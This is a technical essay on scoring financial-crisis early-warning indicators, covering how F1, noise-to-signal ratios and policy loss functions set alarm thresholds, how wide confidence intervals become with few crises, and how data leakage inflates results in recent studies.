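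The weight F1 gives to a miss depends on the quality of the indicator. A researcher who maximises F1 accepts 1.5 false alarms to catch one more crisis with a very good indicator and 19 with a very poor one, even if the same finance ministry will act on both. The weight also depends on the base rate. For the sensitive indicator in the previous section, it rises from 1.4 to 7 when the base rate falls from 20% to 1%, although neither the indicator nor its user has changed.

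This also explains why a permanent alarm gives the best F1 for an indicator with no information. The probability of a crisis is then always the base rate b. The threshold is half of the best F1, which is b / (1 + b). This is slightly less than b, so the probability is above the threshold in every period.

David Hand and Peter Christen made a related criticism in a 2018 paper on matching records across databases. They rewrote F1 as a weighted arithmetic mean of precision and hit rate, with a weight of events / (events + alarms) on the hit rate. On the S&P 500 record, this weight is 45% for the value-at-risk indicator, which raised 24 alarms, and 71% for the ratio of block volatilities, which raised 8. They argued that the relative importance of precision and hit rate should depend on the problem and the user, and be the same for every method in a comparison.

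The number of false alarms that F1 trades for an extra hit varies between indicators, however the formula is written. F1's usual form, a harmonic mean, does give precision and hit rate equal weight for every method, and the unequal weights appear only when it is rewritten as an arithmetic mean, but the trade-off is the same in both forms. F-star is easier to interpret, but it ranks indicators in the same order as F1 and so has the same best threshold and weights. The most practical defence of F1 is that users often don't know their costs and need some default. They could instead calculate the cost at several values of w, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and shows where the ranking changes.

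Researchers who want to put more weight on misses, or less, often use F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × hits / (alarms + β² × events)

With β = 1 this is F1. F2 emphasises the hit rate, and F0.5 emphasises precision. The best threshold is F-beta / (1 + β²), so the implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm is (1 + β²) / F-beta − 1. At an F2 of 0.5, a miss counts as nine false alarms. The weight equals β², the multiplier on misses in the full formula, only for a perfect indicator. In that case, a miss counts as four false alarms under F2 and a quarter of one under F0.5.

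The difference can reverse a ranking. A user for whom a miss really is worth a quarter of a false alarm should prefer value at risk to the gap between block averages on the S&P 500, since a quarter is less than two-thirds. But the F0.5 scores are 0.733 for value at risk and 0.735 for the gap. At scores this high, F0.5 counts a miss as about 0.7 false alarms, just enough to put the wrong indicator ahead. (A user like this would actually do best with neither indicator, since the false alarms would cost more than the hits are worth.)

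### The noise-to-signal ratio

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart chose the threshold for each of their currency-crisis indicators by minimising the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false positive rate divided by the hit rate. Random alarms have a ratio of about 1, and a lower ratio is better. On a single record, every indicator has the same number of events and quiet periods, so the ratio ranks indicators by false alarms per hit. This gives the same order as ranking them by precision and ignores misses.

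The German index in Peng and colleagues' study shows the problem. It had 26 events, and the published percentages imply these counts:

| Indicator | Hits | False alarms | Misses | False alarms per hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest block volatility | 21 | 8 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.764 |
| Ratio of block volatilities | 5 | 2 | 21 | 0.40 | 0.303 |
| Value at risk | 25 | 11 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.806 |
| Gap between block averages | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.692 |
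| Lowest block average | 10 | 7 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.465 |

The ratio of block volatilities has a better noise-to-signal ratio than value at risk, even though it missed 21 of the 26 falls and value at risk missed only one. Its cost is lower than that of value at risk only if w is below 0.45. Even then, it is never the best option, because its five hits don't make up for its two false alarms if w is below 0.4, and the highest block volatility has a lower cost if w is above 0.375.

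Using the ratio to set a threshold can give even worse results. If a researcher raises the threshold until only the most extreme reading crosses it, the indicator may have one hit and no false alarms. The ratio is then zero, a perfect score, even though the indicator has missed 25 of 26 events. Sarlin and von Schweinitz note that minimising the ratio tends to produce such extreme thresholds when crises are rare.

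The number of false alarms per hit is still useful because an indicator is better than no indicator only if w exceeds that number. Each hit avoids a miss, which has weight w, while each false alarm has weight 1. On the S&P 500, the number is 0.41 for value at risk, so almost anyone could use that indicator. It is 5.8 for the sensitive indicator at a base rate of 1%.

*Evaluating EWIs* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a rule for choosing the threshold: take the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two-thirds of crises. It illustrates the rule with the British credit-to-GDP gap and the crises of 1991 and 2007. Catching one of the two crises gives a hit rate of only 50%, so a threshold has to catch both. Any threshold up to 11.5 points does so, while a higher one misses 2007. The noise-to-signal ratio is lowest at about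 11.5, the top of that range. The threshold the BIS recommends, 9 points, comes from its whole sample of countries.

On the German index, the two-thirds rule excludes the ratio of block volatilities and the lowest block average. It then selects the highest block volatility, which has the lowest loss if w is between about 0.4 and 0.75. Above 0.75, value at risk has a lower loss because it has four fewer misses and only three more false alarms. The BIS says it uses the two-thirds rule because it doesn't know policymakers' preferences. The rule prevents the worst outcomes, but two-thirds is also a preference, and it stays the same whether a precaution is cheap or expensive.

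### Loss functions and usefulness

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, put the preference into the formula. They tested 89 indicators on 18 rich countries, looking for signals up to six quarters before an asset-price boom that would end in unusually weak growth. For each indicator they calculated

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

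where θ, between 0 and 1, is the policymaker's aversion to missing a costly boom. A policymaker without an indicator can ignore the danger, for a loss of θ, or act all the time, for a loss of 1 − θ. The usefulness of an indicator is the smaller of these two numbers minus the indicator's loss.

With θ at 0.5, the best indicator was a worldwide measure of credit relative to its trend. It signaled in 82% of the quarters before a costly boom and in 32% of the others, for a loss of 0.25 and a usefulness of 0.25. With θ at 0.2, the best indicator had a usefulness of only 0.03, because a policymaker who cares that little about misses does nearly as well by ignoring the danger. Yet some noise-to-signal ratios at that setting were as low as 0.12, which Alessi and Detken call excellent by the standards of the literature. One measure of money-supply shocks signaled in only 1% of quiet quarters, but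 it also signaled in only 9% of the quarters before a costly boom, and its usefulness was 0.01.

They thought a θ below 0.5, which means worrying more about false alarms than missed crises, was realistic for central bankers. They reasoned that central bankers face public anger if they end a boom because of a false alarm, and can cushion a bust by cutting interest rates. They added that the financial crisis might have raised the average θ.

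When θ is 0.5, usefulness is half of Peirce's measure, the hit rate minus the false positive rate. The S&P 500 had about 194 quiet days for every event, so a user who sets θ to 0.5 there treats one miss as being as bad as about 194 false alarms. In general, one miss counts as w false alarms, where w is θ / (1 − θ) multiplied by the number of quiet periods per event.

Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, changed the loss function to account for how rare crises are. He gave each miss a weight of μ and each false alarm a weight of 1 − μ, so w is μ / (1 − μ). He also expressed usefulness as a share of the most that any indicator could achieve, and allowed some observations to count more than others, so that a missed crisis in a large economy can weigh more than one in a small economy.

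If events are rare enough that ignoring the danger costs less than a permanent alarm, Sarlin's relative usefulness reduces to

1 − (w × misses + false alarms) / (w × events)

The bottom of the fraction is the cost of missing every event, so the result is the share of that cost that the indicator saves. It is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0 for one that never raises an alarm, and it is negative for an indicator that does more harm than good. For the two S&P 500 indicators, it gives:

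| w | Value at risk | Gap between block averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

F1 ranks the gap above value at risk, 0.816 to 0.773, regardless of the user's w. That ranking is wrong for users whose w is below two-thirds, and for most users the F1 scores greatly understate the difference between the two indicators. At a w of 10, the gap leaves less than 5% of the avoidable cost, while value at risk leaves more than 18%.

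F1 can also favor the wrong indicator for users who worry most about misses. At a base rate of 1%, the cautious indicator in the previous section had a higher F1 than the sensitive one. But for a bank regulator with a w of 50, the sensitive indicator has a relative usefulness of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the cautious one. The sensitive indicator is more useful whenever w is above about 16.

Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter and is hard to use for policy. They recommended keeping their simpler version. The arithmetic partly supports them, because when crises are rare the relevant values of μ are close to 1, where small changes have large effects. Raising μ from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles w, from 9 to 19, and raising it to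 0.99 makes it 99. But this is mostly a problem with the scale. Policymakers could state w directly, since most people would recognize a change from 9 false alarms to 19 as large.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the two loss functions are the same apart from a constant if one converts θ to μ using the base rate. A policymaker who keeps the same weights on each miss and each false alarm therefore has to change θ whenever the base rate changes. Keeping θ fixed as crises become rarer treats each miss as increasingly serious.

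### Fixing the threshold before looking at the data

Researchers usually estimate crisis probabilities first and then search past data for the threshold that would have given the smallest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue that this search fits noise. In the long run the best threshold is 1 / (1 + w), so they recommend using that value instead of searching. As an alternative, they propose giving pre-crisis periods more weight, in proportion to w, when estimating the model, and then using a threshold of 50%.

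One test of these methods used a model of financial crises in 28 countries, re-estimated every quarter from spring 2005 to spring 2009 using only the data available at the time. When a missed crisis counted four times as much as a false alarm (w = 4), the threshold found by search varied between 13% and 28%, although the cost rule gives 20%. A threshold of 13% would suit a user with a w of 6.7, and 28% would suit a user with a w of 2.6. Because the threshold moved, a country could enter or leave the alarm zone with no change in its estimated risk, which a central bank would find hard to explain.

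| Method (w = 4) | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched threshold | 104 | 132 | 60 | 372 |
| Weighted estimation, 50% threshold | 113 | 128 | 51 | 332 |
| Fixed 20% threshold | 117 | 146 | 47 | 334 |
| Permanent alarm | 164 | 187 | 0 | 187 |

Both of their methods had a loss about 10% lower than the searched threshold, but a permanent alarm would have had a far lower loss than any of the three (last row, calculated from their counts). Almost half of the country-quarters in the test came shortly before a crisis, compared with 19% in the years they first estimated the model on. The short formula for usefulness does not apply here, because never raising an alarm would have produced a loss of 656.

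The evidence that fixed thresholds make better forecasts is mixed. With w = 1, the searched threshold gave a slightly lower loss than the alternatives, at 184 against 190. With w = 19, its loss was clearly lower, at 338 against 388 for weighted estimation and 395 for the fixed threshold. In simulations, the alternatives were better on average on new data, but they did better in only slightly more than half of the comparisons, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Sarlin and von Schweinitz explain that a random error in the searched threshold is about as likely to help as to hurt, but the harm is larger than the gain.

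Stability is the stronger argument for a fixed threshold. But a fixed threshold depends on accurate probabilities, and a cluster of crises can bias the estimates. A model trained on calm years may give a probability of 10% when the real risk is 30%, and a fixed threshold of 20% then fails to raise the alarm. A threshold chosen by search can sometimes correct for such a bias, at least if the bias stays the same.

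### A score designed for very rare events

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that F1 and similar scores fail when events are extremely rare, because the thresholds that maximise them move towards the top of the scale. In his simulations, each period has a reading between 0 and 1, averaging 0.625 in event periods and 0.2 in quiet ones. As he made events rarer, from one period in 100 to one in a million, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99. He considers a threshold near the top of the scale useless in practice because it amounts to never raising an alarm.

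But with fixed costs, the threshold ought to rise as events become rarer. The readings in his simulation are not probabilities. A reading of 0.62 is about 44 times as likely in an event period as in a quiet one. If one period in 100 is an event, this reading means a 31% chance of an event. If one in a million is, the chance is about 44 in a million, and acting on it would make sense only if a miss did vastly more harm than a false alarm. Under the cost rule, the user always acts at the same probability of an event, so rarer events require a higher reading.

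His two distributions are simple enough to calculate the best thresholds exactly:

| Events | Threshold with the best F1 | Best F1 | Implied w | Best threshold if w stays at 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 7.6 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 32 | 0.92 |

As events become rarer, the F1 threshold rises less than it should for a user with constant costs, because F1 puts more weight on a miss. Nikolopoulos is right that this weight shouldn't change with the data, but correcting it would make the threshold drift more. His range of thresholds is also wider than the exact range, probably because some of his samples had as few as 20 events. In the same simulations, the best threshold for balanced accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.60, although it does not depend on the base rate.

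His alternative is a "rare-event-stable" score:

hit rate / (α × false positive rate + 1 − α)

The user chooses α between 0 and 1, and a lower α tolerates more false alarms. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so the best threshold does not change as events become rarer, but this leads to a great many false alarms. With α at 0.5, the value-at-risk indicator on the S&P 500 scores 1.70. An indicator that caught all 20 falls but raised 388 false alarms, one for every ten quiet days, would score 1.82. The higher score would come with three more hits and 381 more false alarms, or 127 for each extra hit.

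Nikolopoulos anticipates the objection that a rising threshold is correct when costs are fixed. He replies that in systemic risk, credit regulation and engineering, the cost of a miss grows roughly in inverse proportion to the base rate. This means that if events become ten times rarer, missing one must become ten times as costly. Rarer crises are often worse, so this may be partly true across different kinds of event, such as 5% falls and banking collapses. It is much less plausible for the same kind of event, since adding twenty calm years to a sample does not make the 2008 crash any more costly.

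His test on real data doesn't fit the assumption either. He took a set of consumer loans in which 6.6% of borrowers defaulted and deleted defaulters until they made up only 0.1% of borrowers. The threshold with the best F1 varied between 0.16 and 0.71, which he presents as instability. But deleting some defaulters does not change what the remaining ones cost the lender. He also kept the original probability forecasts, which are far too high for the thinned data. A lender with a w of 20, a cost ratio he considers, should act at 4.8% on the original data, but on the thinned data only when the uncorrected forecast exceeds 78%. For that cost ratio, his method sets α at 0.05 and puts the threshold at about 1%, which would suit a lender for whom a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms.

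## How far a score from a few crises can be trusted

The value-at-risk indicator missed 3 of the 20 abnormal falls on the S&P 500, a miss rate of 15%. If the next fifteen years brought another 20 falls and the indicator worked as well as before, it could easily miss one or five. A score from 20 events is a rough estimate, and because falls come in bunches, it is rougher than a score from 20 independent events would be. Researchers who choose an alarm threshold on the same data that they later score add a second error, which nearly always makes the indicator look better than it is.

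### Intervals for precision and the miss rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The textbook interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of cases. This interval is unreliable when events are few. For 3 misses in 20 it runs from −0.6% to 30.6%, although a miss rate can't be negative. The gap between block averages missed none of the 20 falls, so its standard error is zero and its interval is the single point 0%, even though 20 falls can't prove that the indicator never misses.

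The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 avoids both problems by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. A true miss rate of 36%, for example, would give 7.2 misses in 20 falls on average, with a standard deviation of 2.15. The observed 3 misses lie 1.96 standard deviations below that average, so 36% only just counts as plausible and anything higher doesn't. The same calculation from below stops at 5%. With z = 1.96, the formula is:

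(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Score on the S&P 500 | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, value at risk | 17 of 24 alarms | 70.8% | 51% to 85% |
| Miss rate, value at risk | 3 of 20 events | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Miss rate, gap between block averages | 0 of 20 events | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| False positive rate, value at risk | 7 of about 3,880 quiet days | 0.18% | 0.09% to 0.37% |

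An indicator whose alarms are right only half the time could still score a precision of 71% on 24 alarms. The false positive rate has a very large denominator, but its upper limit is still four times its lower limit because the estimate is based on only 7 false alarms.

For an indicator with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate simplifies to z² / (n + z²). With 20 falls, that is 3.84 / 23.84, or 16%. An indicator would have to catch 73 falls without a miss for the limit to drop to 5%.

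Another approach is to use the record to predict how many future falls the indicator will miss. Lovell and colleagues use a Bayesian method that starts from a prior belief about the rate, updates it with the observed counts, and works out how likely each future count is. If we start by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 3 misses in 20, the chance of missing the next fall is (3 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 18%. For the next 20 falls, the 95% range is 0 to 9 misses, and there is a one-in-five chance of 6 or more, at least double the published rate. Even the indicator with a perfect record has only about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 20 falls.

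### An interval for F1

An interval for F1 can be calculated from F-star, the share of hits among all occasions with an alarm, an event or both. The Wilson formula applies to F-star because it is a proportion, but not directly to F1, which isn't one. Since F1 equals 2 × F-star / (1 + F-star), converting the two ends of the F-star interval gives the interval for F1. For the value-at-risk indicator, 17 hits in 27 occasions give an F-star between 0.44 and 0.78, which corresponds to an F1 between 0.61 and 0.88.

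| Indicator on the S&P 500 | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between block averages | 0.816 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Highest block volatility | 0.783 | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| Value at risk | 0.773 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Lowest block average | 0.651 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Ratio of block volatilities | 0.357 | 0.18 to 0.59 |

The record shows that the ratio of block volatilities is worse than the top three indicators, but it isn't enough to rank those three. Lovell and colleagues warn that this kind of uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers.

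Checking whether two indicators' intervals overlap is a crude way to compare them on the same falls, because a fall that is hard for one to catch is probably hard for the other. A sharper test uses only the falls that one indicator caught and the other missed. The gap caught all 20 falls and value at risk caught 17, so there are three such falls, all in favour of the gap. If the two indicators were equally good, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the gap is better.

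The bootstrap works for any score. The analyst draws 27 occasions at random from the 27 in the record, allowing repeats, recalculates F1, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The method works poorly when a score is near 0 or 1. If an indicator has no misses in the record, it has none in any resample either, so the bootstrap gives a miss rate of exactly 0% every time and, like the textbook formula, falsely suggests that the rate is certain.

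### Resampling whole episodes

All these intervals treat the 20 falls as independent, but several belong to the same crash. An indicator that works well in one week of October 2008 will probably work well in the next, so the second week adds little information.

The usual remedy is to resample whole episodes instead of single falls. In the illustrative split, the 20 falls come from five episodes: nine falls in 2008, five in 2020 and two in each of three smaller scares. If the indicator caught every fall in the two big crashes and missed the first fall of each small scare, resampling single falls gives a 95% interval of 0% to 30% for the miss rate, while resampling five episodes with all their falls gives 3% to 50%. The upper end reaches 50% because some resamples contain only small scares, in which the indicator misses half the falls.

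Drawing whole episodes does not always widen the interval. If all three misses came in 2008, the interval is 0% to 29%, about the same as before. A third of those resamples leave out 2008 and so contain no misses. With five episodes there are only 126 different resamples, and with two there are three. Resamples can only repeat episodes already in the record, so the interval is probably too narrow when there are this few episodes.

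An approximation from survey statistics gives a similar answer. If outcomes within an episode have a correlation of r, and the average fall belongs to an episode with m falls, then n falls carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. Here m is 5.9, because most falls belong to the big crashes. If r is 0.5, the 20 falls count as about 6 independent ones, and the Wilson interval for a 15% miss rate runs from 2% to 55%. Nobody knows r for a record this short, but the calculation shows how much correlation within episodes can reduce the evidence.

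Precision needs the same treatment because false alarms also cluster. The simplest way to resample both is to cut the calendar into long blocks, such as whole years, and draw blocks with all their alarms, events and quiet days. In a study of many countries, each block should include every country. Otherwise the resampling treats the banking crises of 2007 to 2009 as dozens of independent events.

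### The number of events

The hit rate is unreliable when the data contain few events, which is a different problem from events being rare. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) separated the two problems in a simulation, reported in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. They started from about 3 million health records, one mental-health visit per patient, and models that predict suicide attempts from 149 patient characteristics. They generated data sets of 5,000 to 1 million records in which 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84% of patients had the event. For each combination of size and event rate, they trained a model and estimated its scores, repeated this 2,500 times, and compared the estimates with the model's results on a separate set of 1.6 million records.

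The table shows how wide the 95% interval was for the hit rate of one model, a random forest that flagged the 10% of patients with the highest risk.

| Events | Share of patients with the event | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.46% | 0.49 |
| 46 | 0.46% | 0.32 |
| 46 | 0.92% | 0.32 |
| 92 | 0.92% | 0.21 |
| 92 | 1.84% | 0.22 |
| 230 | 0.46% | 0.13 |

With 46 events, the interval around the hit rate is equally wide whether one record in 217 or one in 109 is an event, though the rarer case needs twice as many records to contain 46 events. With 23 events, the hit rate is hardly known. Logistic regression, a simpler model, did far worse with 23 events. Its interval was 1.13 wide, more than the full range of possible hit rates from 0 to 1, because it was estimating 149 effects from so few events.

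When Minus and colleagues trained the random forest on a million records and flagged the top 5% of patients, the hit rate was between 34% and 37% at all three event rates. But as the event became four times as common, precision rose from 3.5% to 11.9% and F1 from 0.06 to 0.18. For a given number of records, estimates of precision and F1 also tended to be less reliable at the lower event rates.

One study concludes that the area under the ROC curve is reliable once there are about 1,000 events. Crisis researchers have far fewer. Estimating a hit rate of 85% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 196 independent events. At the S&P 500's rate of 20 falls in fifteen and a half years, collecting that many would take about 150 years, even if every fall were independent. Adding calm days to the sample or switching from monthly to daily data doesn't help, because neither adds any crises.

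### The five-market averages

Adding markets is one way to get more events, as Peng and colleagues do with five indexes. Averaging the five F1 scores gives the FTSE 100, with 20 falls, the same weight as the Chinese CSI 300, with 52. Pooling the counts before computing F1 gives more weight to markets with more falls.

| Indicator | Average of the five F1 scores | F1 from pooled counts | Pooled F1 without the CSI 300 |
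|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 0.756 | 0.746 | 0.772 |
| Highest block volatility | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.752 |
| Gap between block averages | 0.646 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| Lowest block average | 0.554 | 0.545 | 0.581 |
| Ratio of block volatilities | 0.361 | 0.350 | 0.443 |

Pooling changes little, but leaving out China cuts value at risk's lead over the highest block volatility from 0.068 to 0.020, and its lead over the gap between block averages from 0.12 to 0.04.

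The F-star method gives a pooled interval of 0.69 to 0.79 for value at risk, which just excludes the next-best indicator's score of 0.678. But this calculation treats 144 falls in five markets as independent, although they are closely related. The S&P 500 and the NASDAQ share many companies, and the crashes of autumn 2008 and March 2020 hit nearly every stock market in the world. An interval that accounted for this dependence would be wider and would probably include 0.678.

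The counts are also too small to support comparisons between markets. The precision of value at risk runs from 62% on the Chinese index to 71% on the S&P 500. If its true precision were 65% everywhere, samples of this size would usually show a gap at least that wide. Its miss rates vary more, from 4% in Germany to 19% in China, but chance alone would produce a spread like that about a third of the time.

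### Warning lines set by hand

The Chinese result reflects the alarm thresholds more than the indicators. Peng and colleagues use the same −5% threshold for value at risk in every market, but they set the other indicators' thresholds separately for each market, and the Chinese ones are the strictest. The gap between block averages has to exceed 1.5% to raise an alarm on the S&P 500 and 5% on the CSI 300. It raised only 17 alarms in China, against 52 falls, so its F1 could not have passed 0.49 even if every alarm had been right. Value at risk won there because it raised more alarms, 68 in all, although its precision was slightly lower than that of three of its four rivals. With a lower threshold, the gap might also have raised enough alarms to win.

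Peng and colleagues say that they adjusted the window lengths by hand, through repeated experiments and without a systematic rule. Each block contains 8 returns for the S&P 500, 9 for the NASDAQ, 7 for the British and German indexes and 5 for the Chinese one. They also say that the warning lines depend on the specific crisis, and the published readings support this. On 19 September 2008, the gap was 1.59% on the S&P 500, just over its line of 1.5%, and 2.09% on the NASDAQ, just over its line of 2%. On 23 September, the NASDAQ's ratio of block volatilities was 2.56, just over its line of 2.5. The S&P 500 and the FTSE 100 have a line of 3, and applying that line to the NASDAQ would remove its alarm for the 2008 crisis.

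The scores come from January 2008 to June 2023, a period that includes the crisis to which the lines seem to have been fitted. The value-at-risk indicator's F1 is probably less inflated than the others because there was less to tune. Its −5% line is the same number that defines an abnormal fall, and a stated rule adjusts its window. However, the separate crisis-level alarm takes its rule from September 2008.

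Tuning an indicator can inflate its F1, as a rough calculation shows. The standard error of F1 on the S&P 500 is about 0.07. Suppose an analyst tries ten equally good versions of an indicator and publishes the best. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.11, above the true value. Scores from the same falls are correlated, however, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the inflation to about 0.05. That is still more than the 0.043 difference in F1 between value at risk and the gap on the S&P 500.

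### Testing forward in time

Scoring an indicator on events that were not used to build it removes this inflation. Chronological order also matters for crises, because a model trained on data from 2010 to 2023 and tested on 2008 has already learned from the aftermath of that crisis.

Walk-forward testing scores an indicator on each year using only data from earlier years. The analyst takes the data up to some date, say the end of 2009, and uses them to estimate the model and choose the window lengths and alarm threshold. The analyst then runs the indicator unchanged on 2010 and counts the hits, false alarms and misses. Next, the analyst adds 2010 to the training data, repeats all the choices, and tests on 2011, continuing in this way through the remaining years. The final score is calculated from the total counts across all the test years. The training data keep growing in an expanding design,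 while a rolling design drops the oldest year each time, which adapts faster to changed markets but leaves fewer past crises to learn from.

Any calculation based on the data has to use only the training period. Standardising an indicator with its average over the whole sample can accidentally leak information from the future, as can defining a crisis as the worst 5% of all months. Revised economic statistics leak future information too, since today's figures for 2006 are not the ones policymakers saw in 2006.

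The labels cause a less obvious leak. Suppose each day counts as an event if a crash follows within 60 trading days, and the training data end on day 1,000. The label for day 1,000 then depends on prices up to day 1,060. If the test starts on day 1,001, the model has learned from outcomes inside the test period, and neighbouring days on either side of the border have almost identical readings and labels. The analyst should therefore drop the last 60 days of training data and stop at day 940. In real use, those 60 labels wouldn't exist on day 1,000 anyway, because they depend on later prices.

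For banking crises the gap is much longer. With a five-year warning window, an analyst at the end of 2006 can't yet say that 2003 was a quiet year, and the last quarters that are certainly quiet date from 2001. Dropping the later quarters leaves out a lot of data in a field that has little, but labeling them quiet would train the model to treat the credit boom before 2007 as harmless.

### How recent papers test their models

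The most common mistake is to split the days at random. Pang and Lin (2025), in *Market state transitions and crash early warning in the Chinese stock market*, train decision trees to warn of crashes on the CSI 300 and report a precision of 96.4% and a hit rate of 96.8%. Their data from 2010 to 2024 contain 3,289 normal days and 124 crash days from 22 episodes. To balance the two groups, they copied each crash day 26 times. They then split the data at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four.

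Copying crash days before splitting the data puts copies of the same day in both the training and test data. The published tree was trained on 2,579 crash cases, which is not a multiple of 26, so some days must have copies on both sides of the split. With 26 copies and five random parts, practically every crash day in a test set also appears in the training set, and the tree only has to match it to a copy. Dropping the copies would not be enough, because the inputs summarise the previous 35 or 40 days, which makes adjacent days in the same crash nearly identical cases.

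Arithmetic can correct some of the distortion. A hit rate of 96.8% is 120 of the 124 crash days, and a false positive rate of 3.6% is about 118 of the normal days. In the original, unbalanced data, precision is therefore 120 out of 238 alarms, or 50%, and F1 is 0.66 instead of the published 0.966. Copying each event 26 times also, in effect, counts a miss as being as bad as 26 false alarms, a weight that the paper does not discuss. These corrections don't remove the effect of the leak, so the real scores must be lower still.

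Pang and Lin compared 196 combinations of window lengths and reported the best. They then repeated the random split 20 times and gave a 95% interval for precision of 96.2% to 96.5%. The interval is narrow because it measures only the effect of reshuffling the same 22 episodes, not how the model would perform in a new one.

They say they didn't set aside a separate test period because crashes are so rare and clustered that its results would be unreliable. They are right about that, but leaving out the test hides the uncertainty without reducing it. They do run the finished model forward through time and show that most warnings come close to the start of crashes. But they had already used all fifteen years of data to choose the window lengths and sort the market's history into five states.

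*Explainable Ensemble Learning for Predicting Stock Market Crises* (2026) chooses its alarm threshold more carefully. It trains a random forest on daily prices of stock indexes and large companies, tries thresholds between 10% and 50% on a held-out validation set, and picks 33%, where F1 peaks at 0.786. F1 is similar for thresholds from about 25% to 40%, so choosing the best one probably inflates the score only a little. But because the validation set was used to choose the threshold, the final score should come from a third set.

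Other parts of the same study are harder to accept. It labels a day as a crash when the price is at least 20% below its recent peak, and the inputs are volatility and trend measures from the days just before, so much of the model's score can come from detecting crashes already under way. A later table splits the results by type of market, but every observation falls into one type, emerging-market large companies. The F1 for that group should therefore equal the overall F1, but it is higher, at 0.998, probably because it includes data on which the model was trained. The study also treats missing a crash as much worse than a false alarm, but maximising F1 at 0.786 implies that a missed crash is only about 1.5 times as bad.

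Splitting the data by date is better than splitting at random, but it can still leave the crisis out of the test data. *Systemic Risk Radar* (Neela, 2025) uses networks of correlated stocks to predict crashes, and studies three periods around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 shock. The model trains on the first 80% of days and is tested on the last 20%, with no rebalancing, which is sound. But if each period has its own split, the test data for 2018 to 2021 begin in March 2021, a year after the COVID-19 crash, so the model would train on the crash and be tested on the recovery.

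Neela's labels look 60 days ahead, and the training procedure leaves no gap before the test. A test of about 209 days contains only three or four non-overlapping 60-day windows, however many stocks the network has.

### What happens on unseen crises

Economists have long known that warning systems do worse on new crises than on the ones used to build them. In 1999, Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo of the IMF tested how well three models published before 1997 would have predicted the Asian crisis if used in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts. The third, the threshold-crossing method of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, did better than guessing, and its ranking of countries by risk was somewhat correlated with how badly the crisis hit them.

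More flexible models don't necessarily forecast crises better. Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz compared a standard logit model with several machine-learning methods in *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (2019), using 45 years of data on advanced economies. The machine-learning methods often fitted past data very closely, but the logit model beat them at forecasting periods after the data they were fitted to. This held for different crisis definitions, scores and sets of variables. The IMF's comparison for its Vulnerability Exercise favoured random forests in most cases, so the question isn't settled, but a close fit to past crises is poor evidence for either kind of model.

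The choice of test can also change which model scores best. Liu (2026), in *Leakage-Safe Benchmark Design for Market-Stress Early Warning*, ran the same models through 32 versions of a walk-forward test. The versions differed in their inputs (two sets), horizon (20 or 63 trading days), size of market fall (8% or 10%), training data (expanding or rolling) and rule for choosing the alarm threshold (aiming for a target precision or the highest F1). Each version set the threshold using only the training data. The main models compared were a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a simple rule based on volatility.

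The random forest had the highest area under the precision-recall curve in 18 of the 32 versions, and XGBoost had the highest in 10. XGBoost had the fewest false alarms in 23. XGBoost improved sharply with the richer set of inputs and with expanding training data, while the random forest changed less. A researcher who ran only one version could legitimately have reported either model as the better one.

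Liu's main version uses the smaller set of inputs, a 63-day horizon, an 8% fall and rolling training data. It contains nine episodes of market stress.

| Model | Episodes caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | False alarms a year | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4 of 9 (44%) | 19% to 73% | 21 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | 3 of 9 (33%) | 12% to 65% | 12 | 0.51 |
| Volatility rule | 4 of 9 (44%) | 19% to 73% | 23 | 0.36 |

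The gap between 44% and 33% is one episode. The ROC areas of the two machine-learning models are barely above 0.5, the value for random readings. The volatility rule's area is well below 0.5, so its readings tended to be lower before a fall than at other times. These numbers are far below the 97% that a shuffled test can produce. The protocol doesn't specify a gap between training and test data. Without one, the 63-day horizon would make the last labels in each training period depend on data from the test period. This leak would normally raise the scores, so scores without it may be even lower.

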